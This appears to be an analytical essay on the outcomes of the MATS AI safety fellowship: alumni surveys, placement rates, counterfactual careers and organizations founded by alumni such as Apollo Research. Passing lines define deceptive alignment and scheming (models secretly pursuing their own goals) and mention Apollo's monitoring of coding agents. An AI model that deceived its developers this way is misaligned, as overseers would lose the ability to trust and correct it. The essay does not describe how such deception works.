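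One alumnus regretted the timing. They had since learned more machine learning through ARENA, a technical training program, and would have been better prepared in 2024, but they thought having attended in 2023 might reduce their chance of getting in again. Another described the experience as slightly negative overall. It had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement, though they did not blame only MATS.

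Two of the replies are also unusually direct evidence of a program effect. One respondent said that without MATS they probably would not have gone into technical research, and was unsure whether the change was for the better. Another had left a job as a machine learning engineer and believed they would have become a better engineer by staying. Both described a different career from the one they had, and the question gave them no reason to flatter the program. Their replies also show that a program effect need not benefit the fellow. They are more convincing than a ticked box beside "MATS contributed", but two selected replies can't show how common such changes were.

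### What fellows would otherwise have done

MATS has also asked current fellows what they would be doing if they were not in the program. In summer 2023, when 60 people took part in the main program, 50% said they might have done independent research, 46% said they might have studied independently, and 41% said they might have worked at a technology company (they could choose more than one answer). Thirteen said they would probably have done research with a mentor anyway, and ten of those were students.

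Alumni gave very different accounts of what they would have done without MATS. One would have been writing a thesis in pure mathematics, and another would have helped with capabilities research. A third would have done a remote internship with the same mentor, but doubted that they would have achieved much. In an optional survey of 17 fellows, nine thought they would have spent the summer "somewhat less usefully" without MATS, and eight "much less usefully".

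At the start of the program, MATS asked the next cohort to pick the category that best described what they would most likely have done without MATS. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 24% would have done independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% with one. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. One fellow would have joined Astra, a similar fellowship in Berkeley, or, failing that, continued with a PhD.

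Up to 37% of the winter cohort expected to do alignment research that winter even without MATS. That 29% of surveyed alumni later did independent research is therefore less impressive, because many fellows thought they could do it without the program. MATS may have made them much better at it, but the fact that they are independent researchers is not evidence of that.

In winter 2023-24, seven of the eight fellows who expected to do alignment research with another mentor if they hadn't joined MATS were undergraduates or graduate students. For such students, MATS mostly replaced one supervisor with another. Fellows outside universities were more likely to have had no mentor without MATS.

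The 37% and the 78% of surveyed alumni in the field come from different cohorts and describe different points in people's lives, so the 41-percentage-point difference between them doesn't measure the program's effect. MATS asked about "this winter", and a software engineer who would have kept their job until spring might still have joined an alignment team a year later. Someone who planned to do research alone might have run out of money by March. Estimating the effect on careers requires knowing where these people would have been after a year or two, and the answers provide very little evidence about that.

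Fellows may also be poor judges of their alternatives. Those in the winter cohort had already arranged their lives around MATS when they answered, and some doubted their own alternative plans. One said they would have taken a job as a research engineer at an AI lab, but added that this might not have been realistic. Asking at the start avoids some of the hindsight in the alumni survey, though. When MATS asked alumni how low a stipend they would have accepted, it warned that they already knew how valuable the program had been for them, and that people who found the stipend too low had never joined and so could not answer.

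Kidd has argued that fellows' alternatives were generally worse than they might appear. He says many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with AI safety research experience, who cannot find anything better than MATS. He also reports that fellows who already had such experience generally found the program significantly better than their other options, or critical for finding collaborators or co-founders. He runs MATS, so he has a stake in the question, but he also hears from far more applicants than an outsider does. If he is right about the rejected applicants, their later careers would be much better evidence than fellows' guesses about their alternatives.

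### The survey of 2025

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Respondents came from every stage from the first cohort to the extension that followed summer 2025, with the largest numbers from the cohorts of summer 2024 onwards. The results appear in an online analysis, dated 10 May 2026, of how MATS selects its fellows.

The analysis is unsigned, but someone at MATS evidently produced it, because it uses application records, mentors' evaluations and reviews of fellows' research plans that an outsider would not have. It was meant to improve selection for the autumn 2026 cohort. A note that one data problem had been "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI assistant did at least part of the work. The analysis is therefore better treated as a working document than as a finished report like the one from 2024. The survey data are probably genuine,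 but the written conclusions need checking against the tables.

The analysis gives no response rate. MATS counted 446 fellows a few months later, so if the survey went to everybody, the 123 replies would be a response rate of about 28%, well below the 46% of 2024. The other 72% could all have had a given outcome or all lacked it, so the worst-case range for any outcome would be about 72 percentage points wide. MATS warns that the survey is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and recommends treating it as an upper bound on the program's impact.

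This advice is sensible for outcomes such as having a job or a paper, because the people who did not reply probably had fewer of them. It is less obviously right for estimates of what MATS caused, because alumni can credit the program with too little as well as too much. For example, they may not know what a mentor said about them in private.

#### Skills or connections?

Respondents named the ways in which MATS had helped them, and the analysis lists how often each one came up.

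| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Strengthened résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections from MATS | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from the MATS team | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill comes first in the list, yet the accompanying text concludes that connections and résumés "dominate the list" and that alumni named skill development less often. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* goes further in its summary, which reports that the leading mechanisms are connections and résumé strengthening, "not direct skill development".

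Both readings depend on how one groups the answers. Skill is the most common single answer, just ahead of the résumé. But if the résumé, connections and the mentor's reference all count as ways of getting noticed, together they have 75 of the 126 mentions (60%), against 32 for skill.

The 75 mentions do not show how many people gave these answers, however, because one person could choose several. They could have come from as few as 30 people, if everyone who named connections or a reference also named the résumé, or as many as 75, if nobody chose more than one of the three. The lower figure is less than the 32 people who named skill. The grouping also favours getting noticed, which includes three of the possible answers, while skill includes one. Counting the MATS team's one-to-one support as training would raise the mentions of skill to 45.

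A mentor's reference is hard to classify as either skill or career capital. In a good one, the mentor says they have watched the fellow do strong research for three months, so it depends on the fellow's skill as well as on whom they know. A résumé with a new paper on it is similar. The 2024 survey also put skill ahead of career capital. The safest conclusion is that alumni credit both, and that neither survey shows one to be much more important.

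The answer would matter most when a fellow displaced another candidate, because the field then gains from the fellow's better skills but little from the fellow being easier to find.

#### Employers and publications

The survey also asked where alumni worked, but the published results are not usable. According to the text, between 50% and somewhat over 80% of respondents, depending on the cohort, worked at AI safety organizations, but the table gives at least 83% for every cohort. The table also puts 50% to 100% of each cohort at frontier labs, or about 86 of the 106 people in total. In the latest cohort, 94% supposedly worked at a safety organization and 100% at a frontier lab. An error in coding the answers seems likely. Some overlap is possible if respondents counted a lab's safety team as a safety organization, but it is not believable that four fifths of alumni worked at frontier labs.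 Nanda's fellows do unusually well there, and he could name only seven in 50 doing interpretability at one.

The publication columns look more plausible, though they come from the same table. Among the 12 respondents who were last in the extension after summer 2024, 83% reported a publication since MATS. Among the 18 in the extension after summer 2025, 33% did. The second group had barely begun their extension when the survey went out, so the difference probably reflects time to publish more than ability.

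Respondents who had stayed for an extension were only slightly more likely to report a publication than those who had not. From winter 2023-24 onwards, about 35 of 54 people in the extension groups reported one, compared with 26 of 42 in the others. This gap is smaller than one might expect, since MATS selects people for the extension and then funds them for at least six more months. But these are small groups of volunteers, and the extension groups include more recent fellows.

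### From 80% to 75%

Applicants are most likely to see a single placement rate rather than the results of either survey. In its call for applications in autumn 2025, MATS stated that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, including more than 200 people at organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. MATS dropped the cutoff in its next call, for summer 2026, and wrote that "about 80% of alumni" worked directly in the field. A reader would naturally apply that rate to all 446 fellows mentioned in the same paragraph. By autumn 2026, the rate on MATS's website was 75%, for alumni from before 2026.

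The drop does not necessarily mean that anyone left the field, because the two rates describe different groups. The new one adds the people who finished in 2025. MATS had about 80 fellows in winter 2025 and 98 in summer 2025. Subtracting them from 446 leaves roughly 268 from earlier cohorts, and 80% of those is 214, which fits the claim of more than 200. If the rate for these older alumni stayed at 80%, an overall rate of 75% requires

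(0.75 × 446 − 0.80 × 268) / 178 ≈ 0.67

so about 67% of the 2025 fellows would be in the field. That would not be surprising for people who had finished so recently. Some would have gone back to a degree. Of the 98 fellows in summer 2025, 75 had gone on to a six-month extension, so many had been looking for work for only a few months when the new rate appeared.

The same 75% could also result from a decline among older alumni. If 80% of the 2025 fellows had found work in the field, the rate for earlier cohorts would have fallen to about 72%. The overall rate isn't enough to tell which case occurred. A low rate among recent fellows may rise as they finish their degrees and find jobs, whereas a decline among older alumni would mean that people MATS had already counted as successes were leaving the field.

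MATS also changed its description of the work, from "AI safety/security" in 2025 to "AI alignment, transparency, and security" in 2026, which echoes the program's current full name, Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. MATS does not say alongside either rate whether it counts independent researchers or fellows in a paid extension. That could matter far more than the five-point drop, since leaving out independent researchers would have cut the 2024 survey's rate from 78% to 49%. If MATS reported a rate for each cohort at the same interval after the program, with jobs and independent research separate, those rates would not change merely because a new cohort had graduated.

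## The MATS extension cohort of spring 2024

MATS published outcomes at a fixed interval for one small group, the 36 people who stayed on after the winter 2023-24 program for an extension from April to July 2024. It listed jobs separately from independent research. MATS asked some of them about their plans near the end of the extension, and about five months later asked what they were doing. The results cover all research areas. If interpretability was as common in this group as in the whole winter cohort (44%), about 16 of the 36 worked on it.

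### How the 36 got in

The cohort had passed two rounds of selection. MATS admitted 15% of 429 applicants to the winter program, which gave it 63 fellows. Fifty of them applied for the extension and 36 got in, or about 8% of the original applicants.

For the extension, MATS required fellows to have their mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a strong research plan. The plan had to describe a risk from AI, explain how the research would reduce it and set out the work. MATS alumni and other contractors graded the plans, and the median score in the winter cohort was 76 out of 100.

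Funding was probably the hardest condition to meet. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors rated the average fellow 8.1 out of 10 for further support, so few mentors are likely to have refused an endorsement. But the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports AI safety research, funded only 30 of the 42 fellows who applied. Five more already had grants they could use, so 35 people had funding, almost exactly the number who got in.

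MATS had also designed the research plan around the fund's application, so these two conditions tested much the same thing. Outside grantmakers therefore largely decided the second selection, and they had less reason than MATS to think well of its fellows.

### Plans and outcomes

Sixteen people, mostly from the London office, described their plans at the end of the extension. About 43% ranked joining an existing safety organization first and about 56% ranked it second, though MATS's category also included general engineering and technical work on AI capabilities. The median respondent rated their certainty about their plan 6.5 out of 10.

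Most of the extension cohort wanted to work at a frontier lab. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already topped a survey of the winter cohort's career interests. A commenter on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* found the survey result striking and suspected that most fellows would do more good at a government institute, at the evaluation group METR or in a new organization.

Eighteen people took part in the later survey and interviews, and MATS dates their answers to early December 2024. Its percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

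| Situation in December 2024 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 | 33% |
| PhD program | 4 | 22% |
| Job at an established organization | 3 | 17% |
| No employment | 3 | 17% |
| Co-founded an organization (Decode Research) | 1 | 6% |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 | 6% |

The third row is uncertain because MATS reports two figures for it, 6% (one person) at "technical safety orgs" in the summary and about 17% at "established orgs" in the main text. The table adds up to 18 people with the larger figure but leaves two unaccounted for with the smaller one. Most likely, one person worked at a safety organization and two worked at other kinds of established organizations. One of the two may be the fellow who took a non-safety technical job at a frontier lab.

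MATS also reports that 61% (11 people) were working full time on AI safety and 22% (four people) were doing some safety-related work. Even if the 11 included the founder and all three people at established organizations, the other seven must have been independent researchers or PhD students, so the share who had found jobs was much lower than 61%.

Few people did what they had planned. MATS could identify one who co-founded an organization as intended, two whose first choice was to enter or continue a PhD, and one who joined a safety organization. The last person said the job "probably only happened because of MATS", which is one person's direct claim that the program made the difference.

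Several fellows tried to get jobs at frontier labs, but MATS found no clear case of one who succeeded. Mentors had been much more optimistic in the winter, when they thought 23 of 56 fellows (41%) could probably get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year if they wanted one.

The numbers are too small to show that such jobs were out of reach. MATS does not say how many people with known outcomes had aimed for a lab, but if it was ten, and each had a 41% chance, the probability that all ten would fail is about 0.5%. If each had a 20% chance, it is about 11%. So the mentors were probably too optimistic, even allowing for the few months of their year that remained, but the chance of success might still have been as high as one in five.

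#### The three without work

MATS counted any paid position as employment, whether in a company, a university or another program. By that standard, three of the 18 were still unemployed five months after the extension, and at least one had hoped to work at a frontier lab.

The share of the whole group who were unemployed could have been anywhere from 8%, if all 18 people who did not take part had work, to 58%, if none did. The unemployment count also leaves out several participants who were between positions or doing independent research while they looked for a permanent job.

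MATS said that in these cases it had partly failed to prepare fellows for life after the program, and it planned more career coaching and earlier help for fellows at risk. It thought some people had lacked backup plans, had struggled to move from supervised research into industry, or had too little technical skill or research experience. It also blamed the shortage of safety positions relative to the number of people who wanted them.

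### The shortage of posts in 2024

In April 2024, the month the extension began, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. Anthropic's own team had 17 people, ten of whom it had hired during 2023. About 28 fellows in the winter cohort alone had worked on interpretability of some kind, more than half the number of full-time positions, so fellows who were hired likely displaced other candidates.

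Yet Anthropic was hiring, and expected its team to grow substantially through 2024 and into 2025. Fellows may not have matched the open jobs. At the end of the extension, at least 60% of respondents worried about the experience that technical roles required, and some said top labs wanted three to five years of software or machine learning engineering. Between 30% and 50% raised concerns about visas or location. A fellowship of a few months can't provide years of engineering experience or a work permit.

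Research output was good, with about 75% of the group releasing a paper, a post or code. MATS reports in its summary that 57% of *those* reached a conference, which would be about 43% of everyone, but in its main text that 57% of the whole group published a peer-reviewed paper. Even the lower figure is respectable for four extra months. During the main program, fellows had named their publication record as a career obstacle more often than anything else. Many of them then improved that record but still did not get the job they wanted.

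Ability alone does not explain the high placement rates that MATS advertises. These fellows had beaten more than nine in ten applicants and then won outside funding, yet they did not find jobs quickly, so placement also depends on when someone looks for work. Training alone does not explain the rates either, since these fellows had received more of it than most. MATS could still have had a large effect on this cohort despite the low placement rate, because without it, perhaps none of them would have had a job in the field by December.

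### Doctorates before and after MATS

Some of the four people in PhD programs had probably enrolled before the fellowship, though MATS describes all four as having "transitioned to academia". In the winter cohort, 28% of fellows held a PhD or were working towards one, and 10% held one, so about 18% were already enrolled. At that rate, about three of the 18 respondents would be in a PhD program even if nobody had started one, which leaves about one new student. There may have been more if people with a doctorate to finish tended to skip the extension.

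Philippe Chlenski seems to have returned to his PhD without an extension, as his CV doesn't list one. He began the PhD, in computer science at Columbia, in September 2020 and was in Nanda's stream from November 2023 to March 2024. With Jacob Dunefsky and Nanda, he studied transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate a step of the model's computation. His thesis, *Non-Euclidean Representation Learning with Applications to Metagenomics*, is about modelling genetic data from communities of microbes.

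Chlenski was three years into this degree when he came to MATS, so the degree cannot count as a result of the program, but his next permanent job might. After an internship at Apple on forecasting, he joined Meta in September 2025, where he contributes mechanistic interpretability tools to an open-source library. That work is related to the transcoder paper but not to his thesis topic. Gurnee also finished a doctorate after MATS and then went to work on interpretability at Anthropic. A survey taken five months after the program would have listed both men as PhD students and missed any effect the program had on them.

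Dunefsky, by contrast, finished a combined bachelor's and master's degree at Yale in December 2023 and was a MATS fellow before starting a PhD at Yale on mechanistic interpretability. Although this order makes the PhD look more like a result of the fellowship, MATS may have changed what he works on more than whether he did a doctorate. He had already posted a long interpretability paper in late December 2023, about two weeks before the main research phase began. If he started the PhD in autumn 2024, he had also probably applied before most of the fellowship took place, since American doctoral programs tend to close applications around December for the following autumn.

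For some fellows, a doctorate may also be a way around the shortage of jobs. It offers several years of funding and a supervisor, and MATS observed that moving into academia seemed more achievable than getting into a lab. In its 2024 survey, MATS quotes an alumnus of an earlier cohort who was continuing research from the program as a first-year graduate student at Oxford. But the field moves fast, and some of the 2024 fellows were unsure about committing three or four years to a doctorate. Those who started one that autumn may not look for a job until 2028.

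MATS did not count fellows who left a doctorate, so someone who left a PhD for a lab would appear only as a lab hire. Leaving a doctorate would be a clear change of direction, and quite possibly one that the program caused.

### The cohort in 2025 and 2026

There is little later evidence about the 36. Only four respondents to MATS's alumni survey of late 2025 had this extension as their most recent program. All four had published something since MATS, and three had a paper at a leading conference, but the survey's figures on employers are unusable.

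In June 2026, MATS (2026) repeated its 80% placement rate for alumni from before 2025. The rate covers the spring 2024 group, but MATS does not report that group separately. A rate of 80% for that group would be well above the 61% who were working full time on AI safety in December 2024, but slightly below the 83% we get by adding those who did some safety-related work, so whether it would be an improvement depends on which work counts.

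A few people can be traced by name. Bloom, now at the UK AI Security Institute, is presumably the Decode Research founder in the table. MATS's *Winter 2024* credits him, Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski with a paper that applied sparse autoencoders to attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Alumni*, a copy of MATS's alumni page from March 2026, lists Krzyzanowski at Poseidon Research, though his own text on the page describes him as an independent researcher in mechanistic interpretability. It is unclear whether he took the extension.

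Bloom's job fits the view that growth in hiring accounts for some later placements, since government AI safety institutes did not exist when MATS held its career fair in the summer of 2023. Fellows may also have needed more time. Kidd has argued that developing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship, in which case five months was too early to judge anyone.

One cohort's history is not enough to separate these explanations, because the job market may change during the two years in which fellows develop. It would help to follow several cohorts. If fellows who finished in 2025 were more likely to have a job five months after finishing than those who finished in 2024, growth in hiring would be a good explanation, provided the two groups were equally able. If older alumni were doing better than recent ones on the same date, that would suggest that having more time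 to develop mattered.

Neither comparison would isolate the fellowship's effect, because that requires a comparison group of people who did not take part. The closest available group is the 14 winter fellows who applied for the extension and did not get in. They had the same main program and faced the same job market, and MATS should still have their research plan scores. However, many of them presumably lacked outside funding, so any difference in outcomes would partly reflect money. The comparison could also measure only what the extension added, and it would be imprecise. If 80% of 36 extension fellows and 60% of these 14 succeeded, the margin of error on the difference would be about 29 percentage points either way.

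## Organizations founded or staffed by alumni

Fellows who could not find a job in the field could also try to found an organization. A fellow who takes an existing post may displace another candidate, but a founder who raises money for eight posts adds eight, unless the money would have paid for similar posts elsewhere. In his 2023 essay *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn argued for new organizations mainly because existing ones were turning away so many capable people. He wanted at least half of MATS fellows to find jobs straight after the program and thought the field was not close to that. He had just founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and admitted that this made him biased.

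### How Apollo Research began

In Hobbhahn's first week at university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI that far exceeds human abilities. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then did a master's degree and began a PhD in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. In 2022, a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let him do safety research on the side. He paused the PhD and joined MATS for the winter of 2022-23, with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as his mentor. Before starting Apollo, he came to believe that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but does not, and that nobody was building tests for it.

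This history comes from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who asked Hobbhahn what had mattered most. He said Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to develop an agenda, run experiments and find his first colleagues. On the MATS alumni page *Marius Hobbhahn*, he writes that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because founders need to know and trust each other. At MATS he could get to know people and watch their research progress before anyone had to commit.

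The timing supports him. His cohort spent six weeks online and two months together in Berkeley, and Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch on 29 May, within months of the program. His explanation is also specific, and his advice in the 2023 essay is consistent with it. He advised would-be founders to work together in groups of two to five for half a year before committing, and recommended MATS as a good place to start.

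The launch team is further evidence, though less clear. Apollo Research began with eight people, which it called unusually large, and expected this to work because many of them had worked together before, though it did not say where. Hobbhahn's claim would be very strong if most of them had met at MATS, but if they mostly knew each other from earlier jobs, MATS would have contributed less than he remembers. The members' career histories could settle this better than another testimonial.

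Hobbhahn can reliably say how he met his colleagues, but he can't know what would have happened to the idea without him. Another evaluation group, ARC Evals, already existed. According to Apollo, ARC Evals studied a broader range of dangerous abilities, mostly by observing what models did, and intended to use interpretability eventually. Apollo planned to concentrate on deception and to study models' internals from the start. Without Apollo, ARC Evals or a frontier lab might have taken up the same work a year or two later. In that case, the program's effect would be that the research started a year or two earlier, plus whatever a second independent team added. Apollo argued that a second team would be worth having even if it did the same work as the first.

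The founders would also have done something else if they hadn't started Apollo, so the field gained the difference between what they achieved together and what they would have achieved separately. Hobbhahn might have finished his PhD or joined a lab, and Apollo described the other seven as having strong backgrounds in alignment research.

#### Apollo's interpretability work

MATS deserves less credit for Apollo's interpretability research than for Apollo's existence. Interpretability was half of Apollo's agenda at launch, and part of that research continued an existing approach to superposition, the hypothesis that motivates sparse autoencoders. Lee Sharkey, who led research strategy, was last author on the early sparse autoencoder paper that MATS lists among its fellows' work. He would probably have pursued this research somewhere even if Apollo had never existed.

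In 2023, Apollo Research named Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun to lead its interpretability work, with Sharkey advising. In its first year, Apollo published a new way of training sparse autoencoders and a mathematical account of how networks might compute in superposition. It also mentored fellows in MATS, the program without which Apollo might not have been founded.

Interpretability is much less prominent at Apollo Research now than it was in 2023. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes research on scheming (models secretly pursuing goals of their own), a product that monitors coding agents, and work on governance. In 2023 it was reasonable to count Apollo among the interpretability organizations founded by alumni, but I would hesitate to do so now.

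### When several causes were each necessary

Besides MATS, Hobbhahn credits people who had taken AI safety seriously early on, personal grants, encouragement from Hubinger and others in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital. He said the grants mattered because they removed his worries about money and a stable career, and because someone had been willing to bet on him.

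Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the grant, the doctorate and MATS were each necessary. Let G, P and M equal 1 if Hobbhahn had each of them and 0 if he did not, and let A equal 1 if Apollo exists. Then

A = G × P × M

All three happened, so A = 1. If any one of them had not happened, A would be 0, so each has an effect of one whole Apollo. These effects add up to three Apollos, although there is only one.

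Each claim is still correct, because each is about what would have happened if one thing had been missing and everything else had stayed the same. But the effects shouldn't be added together, even if no single factor was strictly necessary. For example, if Apollo's chance of existing would have been 5% without MATS, 50% without the grant and 60% without the doctorate, the effects would be 95, 50 and 40 percentage points, which add up to 185.

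This double counting could easily happen. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, helped to fund MATS, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* lists a grant of $1,535,480 for startup costs in June 2023. A funder that judged each grant by what would have happened without it could count Apollo's work twice, once for funding MATS and once for funding Apollo. The Apollo grant came after the launch, when Apollo already had some starter funding and estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. Apollo therefore did not need the grant to begin, though it may have needed it to grow or survive.

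The causes also influenced each other. Hobbhahn's grant may have helped him get into MATS by giving him research to show. On Apollo's Manifund fundraising page, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, a donor, presumably Hubinger, said he was confident in Hobbhahn partly because he had mentored him. The donor also thought Apollo's agenda was close to the one he would have designed himself, but worried that Apollo might be growing too quickly. Through this mentor, the fellowship gave Hobbhahn a reference that helped with funders, much as other fellows get references for employers.

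The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, is one way to divide credit so that the shares add up to the whole. The causes are added one at a time, in every possible order, and each is credited with the average difference it makes when added. With three necessary causes, Apollo exists only once the last one is added. Each cause is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

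But the shares depend on how we divide up the causes. If Hubinger's mentoring and the other fellows were both necessary, and we count them separately, there are four causes with a quarter each. MATS provided two of them, so its share rises from a third to a half, although the history is the same. I would use such shares only to avoid counting the same organization several times when adding up the effects of different programs. The full effect is the right measure for deciding whether to keep MATS open while everything else continues.

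The credit given to each program can also add up to less than their combined effect. If Hobbhahn could have met suitable colleagues at either MATS or another program, removing one program would have changed nothing, so each would get zero credit even if Apollo needed at least one of the two. His essay recommended the Lightcone offices in Berkeley and a hub in London as other places where founders could meet. There were fewer such alternatives in early 2023 than there are now, which is one reason to find his claim more believable than the same claim from a recent fellow.

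### Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and Decode Research

Founders of three other organizations described MATS's influence in its 2024 alumni survey. MATS published only a selection of the answers, so these may not be typical.

| Organization | What its founder said about MATS's influence |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | It would not exist without MATS |
| Cadenza Labs | "Probably no version" would have happened otherwise |
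| PRISM Eval | "Possibly no version" otherwise; also more than six months sooner and much better |
| Timaeus | "Very hard to say"; something like its agenda would probably have come into existence |

Timaeus studies how a neural network's internal structure forms during training, an approach called developmental interpretability. It draws on singular learning theory, which describes mathematically how models learn when many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, was in the same MATS cohort as Hobbhahn, with the same mentor. During that time he became interested in how models develop, and he then helped organize two conferences from which the Timaeus agenda emerged.

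The founder who answered the survey for Timaeus added that "we probably accelerated it by more than a year". If "we" means the founders, the year is Timaeus's effect on the research agenda, and MATS caused only the part of it that depended on the fellowship. Another survey answer concerned two conferences on singular learning theory and alignment, presumably the same ones. The respondent ticked that probably no version of them would have happened without MATS, that MATS sped them up by less than six months, and that it sped them up by more than six months. These can't all be true. People seem to find this kind of question hard to answer, even about events they organized themselves.

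Hoogland is much more certain about his own career. On MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, he calls the program "the inflection point" that set him up to become a technical AI safety researcher. This is consistent with the uncertain survey answer, because a fellowship can change who develops an idea without changing whether somebody develops it. Hoogland's claim is about who, which he is in a much better position to judge.

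Cadenza Labs also came out of the winter 2022-23 cohort. Its team formed during the first part of the program around work by Kaarel, its research lead, on finding out what information a model holds from its internal activity. Hobbhahn wrote in 2023 that, although Kaarel and Hoogland were both fairly junior, he would give each of their projects at least $500,000 for a year if he had the money. Another member of the cohort, Thomas Larsen, later founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization.

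Four organizations from 58 fellows is a lot. MATS may have been especially helpful to founders that winter, perhaps because it was still small enough for fellows to get to know most of their peers. But in 2023 there were also more obvious gaps for new organizations to fill. Larsen had already attended an earlier cohort and went on to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before founding anything, so MATS was only part of his path to becoming a founder.

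Decode Research is harder to assign to a cohort. Bloom, its co-founder, was a fellow in winter 2023-24, but MATS's *Michael Pearce* says a summer 2024 fellow co-founded it. Two of the founders may have been alumni, or MATS may have credited one person to two cohorts.

Bloom wrote SAE Lens, a software library for training and studying sparse autoencoders, so building interpretability tools was a natural next step for him. In his endorsement of MATS, he discusses skills and contacts but does not claim that Decode Research would not exist without the program. MATS's current biography of him omits Decode Research, so a count based on current jobs would not include him as a founder.

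### Goodfire

Goodfire is an interpretability company, but MATS deserves little credit for its founding. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in June 2024. Ho and Balsam had worked together before. McGrath was at DeepMind from 2019 to late 2023, and MATS describes him as a mentor in *Thomas McGrath*. None of the three appears to have been a MATS fellow. Kidd partly credits Halcyon Futures, an incubator, with launching Goodfire.

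McGrath knew MATS fellows' work well. He lists *Copy Suppression*, Conmy and McDougall's paper with Nanda, among his projects at DeepMind, so he had seen what fellows could do about a year before he co-founded Goodfire. This may have helped later fellows get jobs there, but it is not evidence that the company depended on MATS.

Michael Pearce is the clearest case of a fellow on Goodfire's research staff. He was in MATS's summer 2024 cohort, and Goodfire lists him alongside Balsam under interpretability for scientific discovery, which means studying scientific models to extract what they have learned about nature. The founders started the company at about the time his cohort began, so he had a new potential employer in his field as he was finishing the program. Goodfire also runs its own three-month fellowship, which pairs each fellow with a senior researcher. MATS lists Goodfire as an employer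 of its alumni but doesn't say how many work there.

There is little evidence about people who came to Goodfire from Apollo. Sharkey, Bushnaq and Braun are the obvious people to check, since they led interpretability at Apollo and it is no longer a main part of Apollo's work. If they did move, MATS may have had some indirect influence on Goodfire, but only to the extent that Apollo depended on MATS and changed what these researchers went on to do. They were already working on interpretability when Apollo launched, so I would not give MATS much credit for this route.

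### "Around 10%" of alumni

MATS's claim about founders covers all its research areas. In autumn 2025, MATS wrote that 10% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 had co-founded "active" AI safety or security startups. One version of its next call for applications, on a mailing list, kept the graduation cutoff and the condition that the startups be active. Another version gave the figure as "around 10%" of alumni, without either condition. That version also omitted the graduation cutoff from the placement rate.

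With about 268 alumni from before 2025, the stricter claim implies about 27 founders, whereas 10% of all 446 fellows would be about 45.

Both versions count people, not organizations. Three alumni who start a company together count as three founders, so 27 founders could mean anything from perhaps ten organizations to 27. "Startup" is also used broadly, since the examples include Timaeus, a research organization, and Apollo, which began under a nonprofit's sponsorship. Counting only "active" organizations avoids claiming credit for those that closed, but hides how often alumni fail. If half of their organizations had closed and each founder had tried only once, about 20% of alumni would have tried to found something.

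Together, the calls list seven organizations: Apollo, Atla AI, Timaeus, Leap Labs, Theorem, Workshop Labs and Simplex. Timaeus is clearly an interpretability organization, and Apollo was partly one when it began. Simplex and Leap Labs have also worked on interpretability. So have Decode Research and Cadenza Labs, which the calls do not list, bringing the total to six. There may be more, because both lists end with "and more".

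The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports a similar share. Mentors judged that nine of the 56 fellows they evaluated (16%) could found a new AI safety research organization. It would be surprising if most people able to do this had done it, so the 10% probably includes organizations that the mentors would not have counted, such as companies with a product to sell.

Even with a good comparison group, it would be hard to estimate how many of these alumni became founders because of MATS. Suppose 10% of fellows near the admission cutoff founded something, against 5% of the applicants who just missed it. MATS would have doubled the rate, but a study would need about 210 people on each side of the cutoff to bring the margin of error down to 5 percentage points, the size of the difference itself. MATS had fewer than 300 alumni in total before 2025, so individual histories are likely to remain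 the main evidence about founders.

### Should new researchers found organizations?

Nanda doubts that founding an organization is a good choice for most people leaving a fellowship. He was responding to Kidd's late 2025 essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, which argued that the field gives researchers too much status compared with people who build organizations. Nanda recommends founding only after some experience in the field. A founder must keep deciding what is most worth doing, has no mentor to defer to, and often gets no clear sign that a decision was wrong. This applies even to organizations that follow an existing research agenda. He added that "most attempts to found mech interp orgs seem doomed to me".

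He struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder, though he did not object to inexperienced people founding something with an experienced partner.

Someone asked whether Apollo had had the experienced person Nanda's rule calls for. One person suggested Chris Akin, its chief operating officer, but another pointed out that Nanda had meant experience in AI safety. Sharkey seems a better answer to me, because he was already working on sparse autoencoders and led research strategy from the start. Hobbhahn had done safety research for only about a year, mostly alongside a PhD. With Sharkey, Apollo fits Nanda's rule reasonably well, so it would be a poor precedent for a group made up entirely of recent fellows.

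Kidd agreed that strong researchers should lead research startups, but he thinks people learn to found organizations mainly by doing it. He reminded Nanda that MATS had asked him to mentor when he had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience, and that the decision had worked out well. He also thinks a healthy field would have many small startups, most of which fail. This could be bad advice for an individual fellow, who has only one career to risk, even if it is true of the field.

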